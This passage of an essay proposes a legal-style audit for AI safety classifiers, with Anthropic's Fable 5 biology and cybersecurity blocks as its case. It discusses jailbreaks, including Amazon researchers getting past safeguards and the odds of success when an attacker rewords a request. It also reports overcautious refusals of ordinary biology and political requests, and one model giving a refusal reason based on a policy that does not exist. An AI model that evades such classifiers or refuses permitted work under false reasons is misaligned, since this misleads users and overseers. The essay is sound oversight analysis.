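| Alternatives compared | The same tests on every available measure, with the tolerance fixed beforehand | The developer | A less costly measure protects equally well, or the developer tested none |
| Remaining loss justified | The smallest harm per missed request that would justify the block, with reasons to believe it | The developer; the level of review determines who approves | The developer gives no figure, or acts on a different one elsewhere |
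| Procedure in place | Notice, appeal, a date for re-examination and access for an outside auditor | The developer; the auditor tries each one out | Any of the four is missing |

The auditor marks each finding as met, not met or not shown. "Not met" means the evidence points to a failure, and "not shown" means the evidence would fit either a success or a failure.

### Why the developer has to prove its case

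The last row of the table comes from a case about film censorship. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors before showing it. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, challenged the rule by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without permission. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction.

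Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, objected to Maryland's procedure but did not forbid states to review films in advance. If the board rejected a film, the exhibitor had to go to court and persuade a judge that the film was lawful, and the ban stayed in force in the meantime. In the only reported case that gave a timetable, the first court ruling took four months and the final one six. Few exhibitors would go to that trouble for one film, so the board's decision would usually be final in practice.

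The Court therefore required three safeguards. The censor has to prove that the law does not protect the film. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court itself. The court must then decide promptly. Brennan reasoned that the board should not make the final decision because a censor's job is to censor, so a board is likely to care less about free expression than a court does. A safety team at an AI company is in a similar position, because it studies every successful attack and may never hear from the microbiologist who gave up on the model and used a textbook.

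In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require these safeguards for permits to hold large events in a public park, because the permit decisions did not depend on what the organizers wanted to say. A biology classifier acts on the content of a request, so film censorship is the closer comparison.

A developer can't take millions of blocks to a judge. The proposed audit keeps the burden of proof and the deadline and adds four duties that a company could carry out.

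The first is notice. A blocked user should learn at once that a classifier intervened, what broad subject triggered it, which model answered instead and how to appeal. The developer can keep the exact trigger secret, since an attacker would use it to reword the request.

The user also needs an appeal to someone who did not build the classifier. A reasonable deadline might be seven days, or one day if a patient's treatment depends on the answer, though both figures are illustrative. Under *Freedman*, a censor that misses its deadline can no longer block the material, but a developer cannot safely release instructions about a dangerous virus just because a review ran late. Attackers would flood it with appeals to cause delays. The record should instead count every appeal decided late as a wrongful block, so that delay makes the developer's figures worse.

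Every block needs a review date, when the developer must either renew it with fresh evidence or narrow it. An outside auditor needs access to log samples, past versions of the classifier and safety test results, under a duty of confidentiality where necessary.

The burden of proof also affects the marks. On the re-examination date, any finding that is still "not shown" becomes "not met".

### A launch with almost all biology blocked

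Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has the same weights but fewer safeguards, and only selected partners received it. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competitor. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model.

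For earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It no longer trusted that approach, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at practical science. In one test, several models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a type of virus used to carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models without any training for the task, and someone trying to design a dangerous virus could use the same skill.

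Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes larger exercises with people. In one, six biologists each worked with an expert in using AI. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the generalist teams produced better plans than any specialist team. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

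This is worrying evidence, because a shortage of specialists is one of the main obstacles to making new biological weapons. But only six teams took part, all of them had the model, and the figure for time saved is the graders' guess. A separate chemistry trial compared seven chemists using the model with three using only the Internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift there too, along with errors in arithmetic and chemical notation.

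Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team developing a new weapon, but that it did not replace most world-class experts. The company called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Under the standard the Supreme Court used in *Holder*, a forecast of this kind could justify acting before any attack, but it would not justify every measure.

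Anthropic chose a very wide safety margin. It gives the fullest account of how a margin works in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which is about cybersecurity, but the principle is the same in biology. Suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, and that a truly dangerous request deserves at least 60. If the classifier sometimes scores a request 20 points too low, the developer has to block everything from 40 upward to be safe. Requests that deserve a score between 40 and 59 are the margin. (The numbers are illustrative.)

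The margin also protects against some jailbreaks. If a clever wording lowers every score by 15 points, a harmless request that should score 50 gets through, but a request that should score 60 scores 45 and stays blocked. This is why Anthropic argues that most successful jailbreaks of Fable 5 reached only material in the margin.

The width of the margin depends on how far off the classifier's scores can be. A developer whose classifier was never more than five points out could begin blocking at 55 and get the same protection from ordinary errors. The margin therefore blocks some legitimate users because the classifier is imprecise, and the developer can narrow it by building a better one.

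Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is not a false-positive rate, because it counts sessions instead of requests, combines biology with every other subject and includes correct blocks. It could also be low simply because most people use the model for something other than biology.

An outside test from the first days after launch gives a better idea of what happened to people who did ask about biology. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 120 questions, 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam described earlier.

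| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions asked what happens to a population of giraffes when the environment favors tall ones. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

The overall block rate was 36%, but that figure depends entirely on the choice of subjects. If the tester had used eight humanities subjects, it might have been zero. The classifier blocked more questions in high-school biology than in virology, but with only 15 questions in each, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Still, it blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, so the true rate for questions of this kind is very unlikely to be below 78%. These questions have been public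 for years, so blocking them could not have protected anyone.

Besides the number of blocks, users complained that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task, and the blocking became a running joke, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In the outside test, a blocked question in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, produced an error message that the request appeared to violate the company's usage policy. A student who asks about giraffes can see from this message that something went wrong, but the reason it gives is false.

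A single mistake could also affect many answers. In Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, a chat that falls back to Opus stays there until the user starts a new one, according to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*. If the classifier wrongly flags the third of 20 questions, the weaker model answers 18 of them. An auditor who counted only the flag would record one wrongful block and miss the other 17 answers.

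### The restriction that users could not see

The hidden limit on Fable's help with building leading AI models covered work such as designing AI chips and setting up the systems that train large models. Anthropic feared that the model would speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards.

On June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, by frb1, preserves the statement.

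Anthropic defended the original decision on grounds that an auditor should take seriously. People can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to withstand attack, and building one that does takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and the company said this one had produced very few false positives and that it expected more after the change. It still called secrecy "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

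Two parts of the audit can conflict, since notifying users may increase wrongful blocks. *Freedman* suggests that notice should usually take priority, because nobody can appeal a decision they do not know about. Outsiders also could not check the claim about false positives while the restriction was hidden.

The secrecy could also affect research. Someone who compared Fable with another model on a restricted task would have attributed the safeguard's effects to the model. One user quoted by frb1 welcomed the change because testers could now tell which model had produced each answer. Another was less impressed, because each switch meant stopping the answer, choosing Fable again and retrying.

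Notice still varied by product. In Anthropic's apps, the user saw which model had answered. Developers who connected their own programs to Fable got a refusal with a category and a reason, and could arrange for another model to take over. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report on outside tests of the model, found that Claude Code recorded a switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. Most users will never see a notice in a log, so they have little chance to object.

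Claude Code users could send feedback, app users could click a thumbs-down button, and API users could submit an appeal form. Anthropic said these reports helped it tune the classifiers. But a person who clicks the button does not get a ruling, while under *Freedman* she would be entitled to a decision by a certain date.

### An order against foreigners that shut out everyone

On June 12, three days after the launch, the U.S. government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using them. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5*.

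As with Pennsylvania's website blocks, enforcement reached much further than the rule. An American nurse lost access to the model although the order did not cover her. The auditor should count that loss against the order, since the government could have found out beforehand whether the company could tell users apart. A delay of a few days to set up identity checks might have spared many users like her, although checking everyone's nationality would also have been a burden.

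The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and made it identify weaknesses in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness.

Anthropic then ran the comparison that the audit requires under "harm reduced" by giving the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, so an auditor would want someone else to repeat the test. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

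Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. The new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, not to cyberattacks in general, and attackers who know about the change will try something else. Anthropic says the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that other models could also do, so blocking it may have reduced the danger very little. The change also meant more interruptions for programmers. The best argument for the new classifier is that it helped end a suspension that had been far worse for all users. But that benefit came from satisfying the government, and an auditor should not record it as protection against hackers.

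### Grading a bypass

The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began to draft one, with four criteria, alongside Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | The jailbreak gives even experts significant new help |
| Breadth | It works on one narrow target | It works on many kinds of attack |
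| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

After Fable's return, Anthropic published a fuller version for cybersecurity. The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy it is to use.

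Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would get level 0, even though the model does the same thing, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

The technique in Amazon's report would apparently also get level 0 by this method. That does not prove the government overreacted, since Anthropic designed the scale after the dispute and supplied the evidence about other models. But the scale would have given both sides a specific question to settle, whether other tools could do the same, and they could have tested that in days.

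The audit record uses these grades to describe how a safeguard fails. An auditor learns very little from "12 jailbreaks found" but can identify a real problem if the developer reports 11 at level 0 and one at level 3. The auditor should watch for one bias in Anthropic's draft, which lets reviewers raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger but never lets them lower it. This makes sense for emergencies, but over many cases it will push developers toward more blocking, and the draft has no matching scale for the harm done by a wrongful block.

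The same publication specifies the hazard in cybersecurity much better than it does with "almost all biology". Anthropic sorts requests into four classes. The classifiers should always block prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power systems. They should also block high-risk work, such as developing exploits, until the company has better ways to recognize legitimate professionals. Low-risk work, such as scanning public systems, leans toward defense. Benign work includes debugging, installing security updates and teaching.

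A programmer can read this list and predict most decisions. But Anthropic says that it still blocks a large fraction of the low-risk class as part of the safety margin, so she cannot predict from the list which low-risk requests will be blocked. The high-risk class also includes finding weaknesses that other widely available models cannot easily find. She cannot apply that item because she has no way of knowing, before she asks, which flaws in her code another model would have found.

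### What an 85% fall in fallbacks means

On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. The company had rewritten what it calls the classifier's constitution, the rules for what the classifier should allow and block. Unlike a legal constitution, these rules give users no rights, and Anthropic can change them whenever it likes. They are also separate from the better-known constitution in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have.

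The main beneficiaries were biology students, health workers and people who wanted to understand a laboratory result. Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which was now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% fall in biology fallbacks reported earlier is a large improvement for ordinary users, but it doesn't show the false-positive rate or how many harmful requests now get through. For example, in a hypothetical month with 10,000 biology requests, 100 of them hazardous, the classifier at launch blocks all 10,000. After the rewrite, it blocks 1,500, and the table gives two ways that could happen.

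| | At launch | After, good version | After, bad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biology requests blocked | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Legitimate requests blocked, out of 9,900 | 9,900 | 1,401 | 1,430 |
| Hazardous requests blocked, out of 100 | 100 | 99 | 70 |
| Hazardous requests that Fable answers | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| False-positive rate for biology | 100% | 14.2% | 14.4% |

Fallbacks drop by 85% in both versions, and legitimate users would hardly notice the difference. But the second version answers 30 times as many hazardous requests as the first. Only a test with hazardous requests can distinguish them. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content, which could be true of either version.

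If the launch classifier blocked nearly every biology request, an 85% fall in blocks implies that about one request in seven still went to the weaker model in Anthropic's tests. Some of those blocks were intended, so the share of wrongful ones would be lower. Real traffic may have a different mix, particularly if researchers had already stopped asking. The 85% figure also combines all of Anthropic's products. An auditor should use the figures for each product, because a fallback in a chat produces a weaker answer, while a block in someone's own software may stop the software altogether.

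Anthropic defended the broad launch by saying that the alternative would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This is a strong argument when the launch is compared with a delay. If the company had waited until August, a biologist would have spent June and July using Opus. With the early launch, she still got Opus for biology and could use Fable for everything else. Apart from interrupted sessions and unexpected refusals, she was no worse off than she would have been with a delay, and millions of other people benefited.

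The argument shows that launching with a broad block was better than not launching, but not that the block had to be so broad. Anthropic could have exempted high-school biology, for instance, or started to admit verified researchers on the first day. Perhaps neither option was ready, or an attacker could have disguised dangerous questions as schoolwork. The company could support these explanations with tests, and they belong in the comparison of alternatives. The argument explains why the company used an unfinished classifier in June, but it was weaker by August, when a narrower one existed.

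### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents it partly as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions.

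This was probably the August improvement reported again. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026), the safety report for 5.1, states that the new version has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Counting the same 85% cut twice would put the remaining fallbacks at about 2% of the original number instead of 15%.

Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity rules in one way and tightened them in another. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for weaknesses in source code, which removes the item that a programmer could not apply. But Anthropic also widened the safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Anthropic still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

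A wider margin should normally block more harmless requests, so these two statements seem to conflict. A better classifier could explain the apparent conflict, and so could the definition of false positives, which Anthropic describes here as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Harmless requests within the margin may then not count, because the company blocks them on purpose. In its August post on biology, however, Anthropic gave low-risk requests in the margin as its example of false positives. A company that changed from one definition to the other could report progress while blocking just as many legitimate requests. This does not show that Anthropic did so, but the possibility is a good reason for the record to list the margin separately.

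Version 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic describes its cybersecurity safeguards as robust on the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Robust safeguards resist attack, but they can still block a great deal of legitimate work. The new version needs its own audit.

### The marks

The table below applies the proposed standard to Fable 5's biology safeguards, and the last row also covers the hidden restriction. The marks draw on Anthropic's announcements, its account of biological risks and new safeguards, and the outside tests. A full audit would also examine the company's detailed results on harmless prompts and jailbreaks, which could change some marks.

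| Finding | At launch | After the August rewrite | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm defined | Not met | Not shown | The first rule covered nearly a whole science. The second exempts many harmless uses, but Anthropic's August description still names whole fields, such as virology, as dual-use |
| Harm reduced | Not shown | Not shown | Anthropic's trials with people measured what the model can do without safeguards, not what an attacker gets with them in place |
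| Wrongful blocks counted | Not shown | Not shown | A share of sessions and a percentage fall are not error rates |
| Adjacent knowledge measured | Met | Met | A classifier leaves the weights alone, and Mythos 5 has the same ones |
| Alternatives compared | Not shown | Not shown | Anthropic compared the broad block with delay, but did not report equal tests of narrower blocks |
| Remaining loss justified | Not shown | Not shown | The company cites a possible catastrophe without saying how much harm each block would have to prevent |
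| Procedure in place | Not met | Not shown | One restriction was secret at first. Users now get notice and can complain, but Anthropic's announcements set no deadline for a ruling and no date for re-examination |

Fable meets only one finding, and it does so easily because Anthropic did not try to remove knowledge from the model. People who receive a weaker answer from Opus still lose something, and the record includes that loss with the wrongful blocks. For cybersecurity, Fable would meet the first finding from July onward, since the four published classes name specific tasks that are allowed and specific tasks that are not.

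Anthropic had the evidence of danger that would justify caution. A finding it has not shown could still be true, and it may have better figures that it has not published. The auditor has to decide how long to accept "not shown".

The biology block scores four points on the proposed scale for strictness of review, assuming a typical refusal lost a researcher some hours of work. It gets two points because at launch it affected far more than 10% of requests from the worst-hit group, one for the lost hours, and one because restoring ordinary access took about two months. Four points means strict review, so the block should end after three months unless an independent reviewer approves its renewal. That deadline would have been September 9. Anthropic had narrowed the block by then, but it had also carried the remaining restrictions over to a new model. Without new evidence, the findings marked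 "not shown" would have become "not met" on that day.

Anthropic could have gathered the evidence without a long research project. It keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives. Within that period, specialists could label a sample of flagged requests from each group of users. Verified researchers, whom the company now admits through its Life Sciences Verification Program, could supply records of their own work.

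To measure protection, testers could send the same 1,000 hazardous requests to the June and August classifiers and count how many each one missed. Publishing the requests might help an attacker, and publishing the exact miss rate might encourage one. But Anthropic already lets government researchers test its safeguards, and it has promised them earlier access to future models. It could ask those researchers to also measure how often the classifiers block legitimate users, and publish the results without the test requests.

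## Where the legal analogy holds and where it fails

An auditor who marks a finding "not met" does not have a court's authority. She is applying tests that judges wrote for governments, and a developer can reasonably ask why it should have to pass them. The answer depends partly on who decided to remove the capability.

### Who decided on the removal

Suppose a model stops answering questions about growing viruses. If the developer made that choice alone, a virologist cannot challenge it under the First Amendment, which restrains only governments. The First Amendment may also protect the developer's choice. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court majority compared a platform's choices about which posts to carry with a newspaper editor's choices, which the First Amendment protects. Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, extends this reasoning to AI companies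 because they select training data and design safeguards. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects blocking speech but not recommending it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026).

On this view, a law that forced a developer to answer every biology question might violate the developer's rights. When a removal is voluntary, the audit therefore has only the force that the developer, its customers or its investors choose to give it. A poor audit result is a reason to change the safeguard, but it doesn't show that anyone broke the law.

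If Congress ordered the same block, the legal tests might apply directly. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate the content of a chatbot's output, and intermediate scrutiny to most rules about privacy or disclosure. An order to block virology regulates the content of the output, so the government might have to prove that no milder measure would work. The developer's comparison of alternatives would then be useful evidence in court.

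A government could also require developers to get a license before releasing a model. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow this if the scheme had clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and put the burden of proof on the government. These safeguards are close to those that *Freedman* required of Maryland's film censors.

Developers have begun to claim speech rights in court. In spring 2026, xAI told a federal court in Colorado that every choice in building its model Grok was an expressive act. But when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the company blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Stanger and Schneier (2026) see a pattern of companies claiming a speaker's rights while avoiding responsibility for their products' output. An auditor can at least insist that a developer who defends its classifier as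 an editorial judgment also accept the wrongful blocks as part of that judgment.

Government pressure without a formal order is harder to classify. During the export controls of June 2026, Anthropic trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier with the government's help, although the controls themselves concerned foreign users. A useful comparison is *Smith v. California* (1959), a Supreme Court case that Barthold describes. Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for having an obscene book in his shop. The Court reasoned that a seller responsible for every book on his shelves will stock fewer, so a law that makes him censor himself also limits what everyone else can read. A developer that blocks harmless requests because it fears a penalty is in much the same position.

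Pressure can also push a developer to remove its safeguards. In 2026, the U.S. government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its models. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, Özden, then a law student, attributes this to the company's refusal to build models that would assist mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Özden argues that writing a model's values and training the model on them are expression, which the government may not compel.

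That argument would also make some safety laws harder to defend. Özden imagines one law that forbids training civilian robots to kill and another that forbids civilian robots to kill. A company could obey the second by adding a software filter or a physical lock, without changing the values it trains into the robot, so Özden thinks Congress could avoid strict scrutiny by choosing that version. By the same logic, a government that wants to prevent help with biological weapons should name the tasks that models must not help with and let developers choose between classifiers, modules and verified access.

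The audit record should state whether the developer removed the capability voluntarily, under pressure or under an order, and include any request from an official. If an official pressed for the removal, the auditor should judge it as she would a government rule and ask both the official and the developer for evidence.

### Whether a model's answers are speech

Even a government order may not have to meet the strictest tests if a model's answers are not protected speech. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that when ChatGPT answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The developer built the model to be able to output almost anything and has never considered most of what it outputs. The user asked because she wanted something new, so the answer is no more her speech than a friend's reply. The model has no constitutional rights, and a company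 has speech rights only because the people in it do.

Salib accepts that the First Amendment still limits how governments may restrict AI answers, because it also gives some protection to listening and to tools for speaking, though under less demanding tests. Salib prefers those tests partly because safety laws narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny would protect the public less. That may be true, and it is a reason to want Salib's argument to succeed, but it doesn't show that the argument is correct.

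Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, lean the other way. They think the law may protect a model's answers through the rights of its creators and, more importantly, through its users' rights to listen and to speak. Volokh (2024) points out in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that existing exceptions, such as the one for defamation, would still apply.

Barthold finds support for the listener's right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Postal Service withhold a Chinese magazine, the *Peking Review*, unless the addressee returned a card saying he wanted it. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement because it burdened the reader's rights. The card resembles verified access, since both make people identify themselves before they receive disfavored material. A government that required verification for every question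 about viruses would have to explain why *Lamont* did not apply. It could reply that political propaganda does not help anyone make a weapon, but that would not justify requiring verification for questions from a high-school biology course.

Mark and Scher take a position between these two camps. They expect courts to treat a model as a tool people use to speak, but not as a speaker itself. They note that the sound of a falling tree does not become speech because someone hears it.

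Scholars also disagree about which parts of a model the law protects. Mark and Scher expect protection for training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not for weights, which only give instructions to a machine. Paradis (2024) argues nearly the reverse in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, treating the weights as an encoded collection of speech that people carefully selected and most algorithms as mere instructions. A law that dictated what developers leave out of the training data could face strict scrutiny if Paradis is right. On Mark and Scher's view, a law about weights would be easier to defend than one that required a filter on the model's answers.

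Courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. A 14-year-old boy killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, and his mother sued its maker, Character.AI. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case continue, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed that reasoning. Lyons thinks strict scrutiny should have applied, because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said.

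OpenAI faces a similar dispute over a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. At a September 2026 panel transcribed by NetCaucus (2026), Megan Iorio of the privacy organization EPIC rejected both the view that everything an AI system produces is speech and the view that none of it is.

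Salib and Barthold disagree about who is speaking when a model produces output, but both accept that people have an interest in receiving information from a model. A wrongful block harms that interest whoever the speaker is, so the auditor doesn't have to wait for the disagreement to be resolved.

### Human rights duties of companies

A developer not bound by the First Amendment may still have duties under international human rights standards. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, argues that these standards protect the right to seek and receive information of any kind, including model output. Governments have to justify restrictions on this right, and companies that offer general-purpose models should respect it too.

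The duty on companies comes from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. A virologist could not sue a developer under them, so they are weaker than a constitutional right. But they apply to voluntary removals, which the First Amendment does not cover, and to developers in every country.

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, based a study of AI models on the principles. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested whether models refuse requests for political criticism more often when the country concerned punishes it. The Board chose five countries that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

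Researchers gave ten models from six companies the same seven requests about four leaders or institutions in each place. Two requests were for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical poem), three were for opinions, and two were for material that referred to violence. In March 2026 the researchers made each request five times, in English and from an Australian Internet address, and received 13,524 responses. They turned off the cloud providers' content filters so that they could study the models themselves. Human reviewers labeled a sample of the responses, and AI classifiers labeled the full set. On a separate test sample, the classifiers agreed with people 97% of the time.

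The models refused 14% of requests for criticism of authorities in the permissive places and 34% in the restrictive ones, though these rates varied widely between models. In both groups of places, they refused 41% of requests for opinions and more than 90% of requests for material about violence.

| Model | Refused criticism, permissive places | Refused criticism, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
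| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Someone planning a lawful protest in Brisbane against the Saudi government may therefore get less help than someone protesting against the British one. The study cannot show why, because ten places are a small sample and they differ in much more than their laws. Taiwan has strong protection for speech but the fifth-highest refusal rate, so the models may be reacting to politically sensitive subjects in general. Whatever the cause, at least one company could have avoided this difference, since Google made both Gemini 3 Pro, which refused some requests for criticism, and Gemini 3 Flash, which refused none.

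An auditor can use the same design to look for collateral loss. She keeps the task fixed and changes only a detail that shouldn't matter under the hazard specification, such as the country where a disease outbreak occurred. If the model explains how to track an outbreak in Chile but refuses for one in China, the refusal is a wrongful restriction. She can run this test without estimating how dangerous the question is.

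The models' explanations were also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer about the Saudi crown prince, once saying that it could not critique any "specific political leader", but it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III. The notice that the audit requires should come from the developer's record of which safeguard was triggered, because a model may explain a refusal with a policy that does not exist.

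The Oversight Board also recommends that companies publish how they respond to government requests that affect their models' answers. That would make it easier to tell whether a company removed a capability voluntarily or after government pressure.

### Removals that nobody can undo

When part of a law is unconstitutional, a court can often strike down one clause and keep the rest, or exempt one person from a rule that stays in force for everyone else. A developer can similarly adjust a classifier by rewriting one rule or loosening the filter for one account. Once a developer has deleted knowledge from a model and published the weights, it can't reverse part of the deletion or exempt one user, because other people hold the copies.

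Suppose a removal wrongly denies doctors and researchers 1,000 useful answers a month, and an auditor discovers the mistake after three months. If the developer used a classifier, it can correct the mistake then, and the total loss is 3,000 answers. If it deleted the knowledge from published weights that people use for two years, the loss is 24,000 answers, eight times as many, even though the auditor found the mistake just as quickly.

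A court reviewing a law can rely partly on later cases to correct its mistakes, but an auditor can't rely on later corrections once a model's weights are published, so she needs more evidence before the release. To gather it while the removal can still be reversed, the developer could offer the reduced model on its own servers for a month, let outside virologists and doctors try their normal work on it, and publish the weights only after fixing the losses they find.

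Publishing dangerous knowledge is also irreversible. If the developer leaves too much virology in the weights, it cannot recall them after release, and the result may be far worse than 24,000 missing answers. Stricter review is therefore a reason to delay publication while either mistake can still be corrected, not a reason to prefer keeping the knowledge. A month's delay would do less harm than either mistake, and the harm is easier to predict.

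The developer can also reduce the loss by keeping a complete model on its own servers for verified users. This would help a university laboratory, but not a hospital that downloaded the weights because it is not allowed to send patient data to another company.

Deletion can also affect people who never chose the model, because companies such as banks and software firms may build products on it. The Oversight Board warns that these companies may find it much harder to override a restriction in the underlying model than to add one of their own. The auditor should count losses in those products as well as in the developer's own chat service.

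### Attackers who learn where the line is

Publishing a law does the public very little harm and gives people fair notice. Some readers look for loopholes, but a judge can later interpret the law in light of its purpose. With a classifier, later review comes too late, because once an attacker has found a wording that gets past it, the model has already given the answer.

Attackers can also try again. If a classifier stops 95% of hazardous attempts and an attacker rewords his question 20 times, his chance of at least one success is

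1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

This assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. If the developer closes an account after three blocked attempts, the attacker's chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, unless he can open new accounts. A fixed list of test requests would give the classifier the same 95% whether or not the developer closes accounts. The auditor comparing a broad classifier with a narrow one should therefore let the testers adapt to each and give them as many attempts as a real attacker would have.

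Knowing the exact boundary of a classifier would save an attacker much of this work. But if a developer keeps everything secret, users get no fair notice and outsiders cannot check the audit. A sensible compromise is to publish the hazard specification and the error rates, but withhold the blocking threshold, the test requests and the wordings that got through. An outside auditor could examine the withheld material under a duty of confidentiality.

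Courts have had trouble with secret evidence as well. Mark and Scher note that a trial for leaking classified information may reveal more of it, so officials often deal with leaks administratively. As a result, courts have ruled on very few of the legal questions. A confidential audit could likewise leave the public with only the company's assurance that the audit took place.

To avoid that, the auditor should choose the log samples herself and publish her labels, the error rates and the number of requests she reviewed. The developer should not be able to dismiss her for an unfavorable result. A second auditor should relabel part of the sample. Even then, outsiders have to trust people they cannot fully check, which is a disadvantage compared with an open court.

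Secrecy also affects honest users more than it may seem to, because a microbiologist who gets one refusal will probably stop asking. A patient attacker can find the classifier's boundary by trial and error, so the developer should explain how each detail it withholds would help an attacker who can already test the classifier.

### Rare catastrophes and practical help

Courts usually judge restrictions meant to prevent litter, noise or blocked doorways, where a mistake does limited harm and witnesses can describe what happened. A 1979 case comes closer to biological weapons. *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to publish an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. A federal court blocked publication at the government's request, reasoning that free speech does not protect information that could destroy free speech and life itself.

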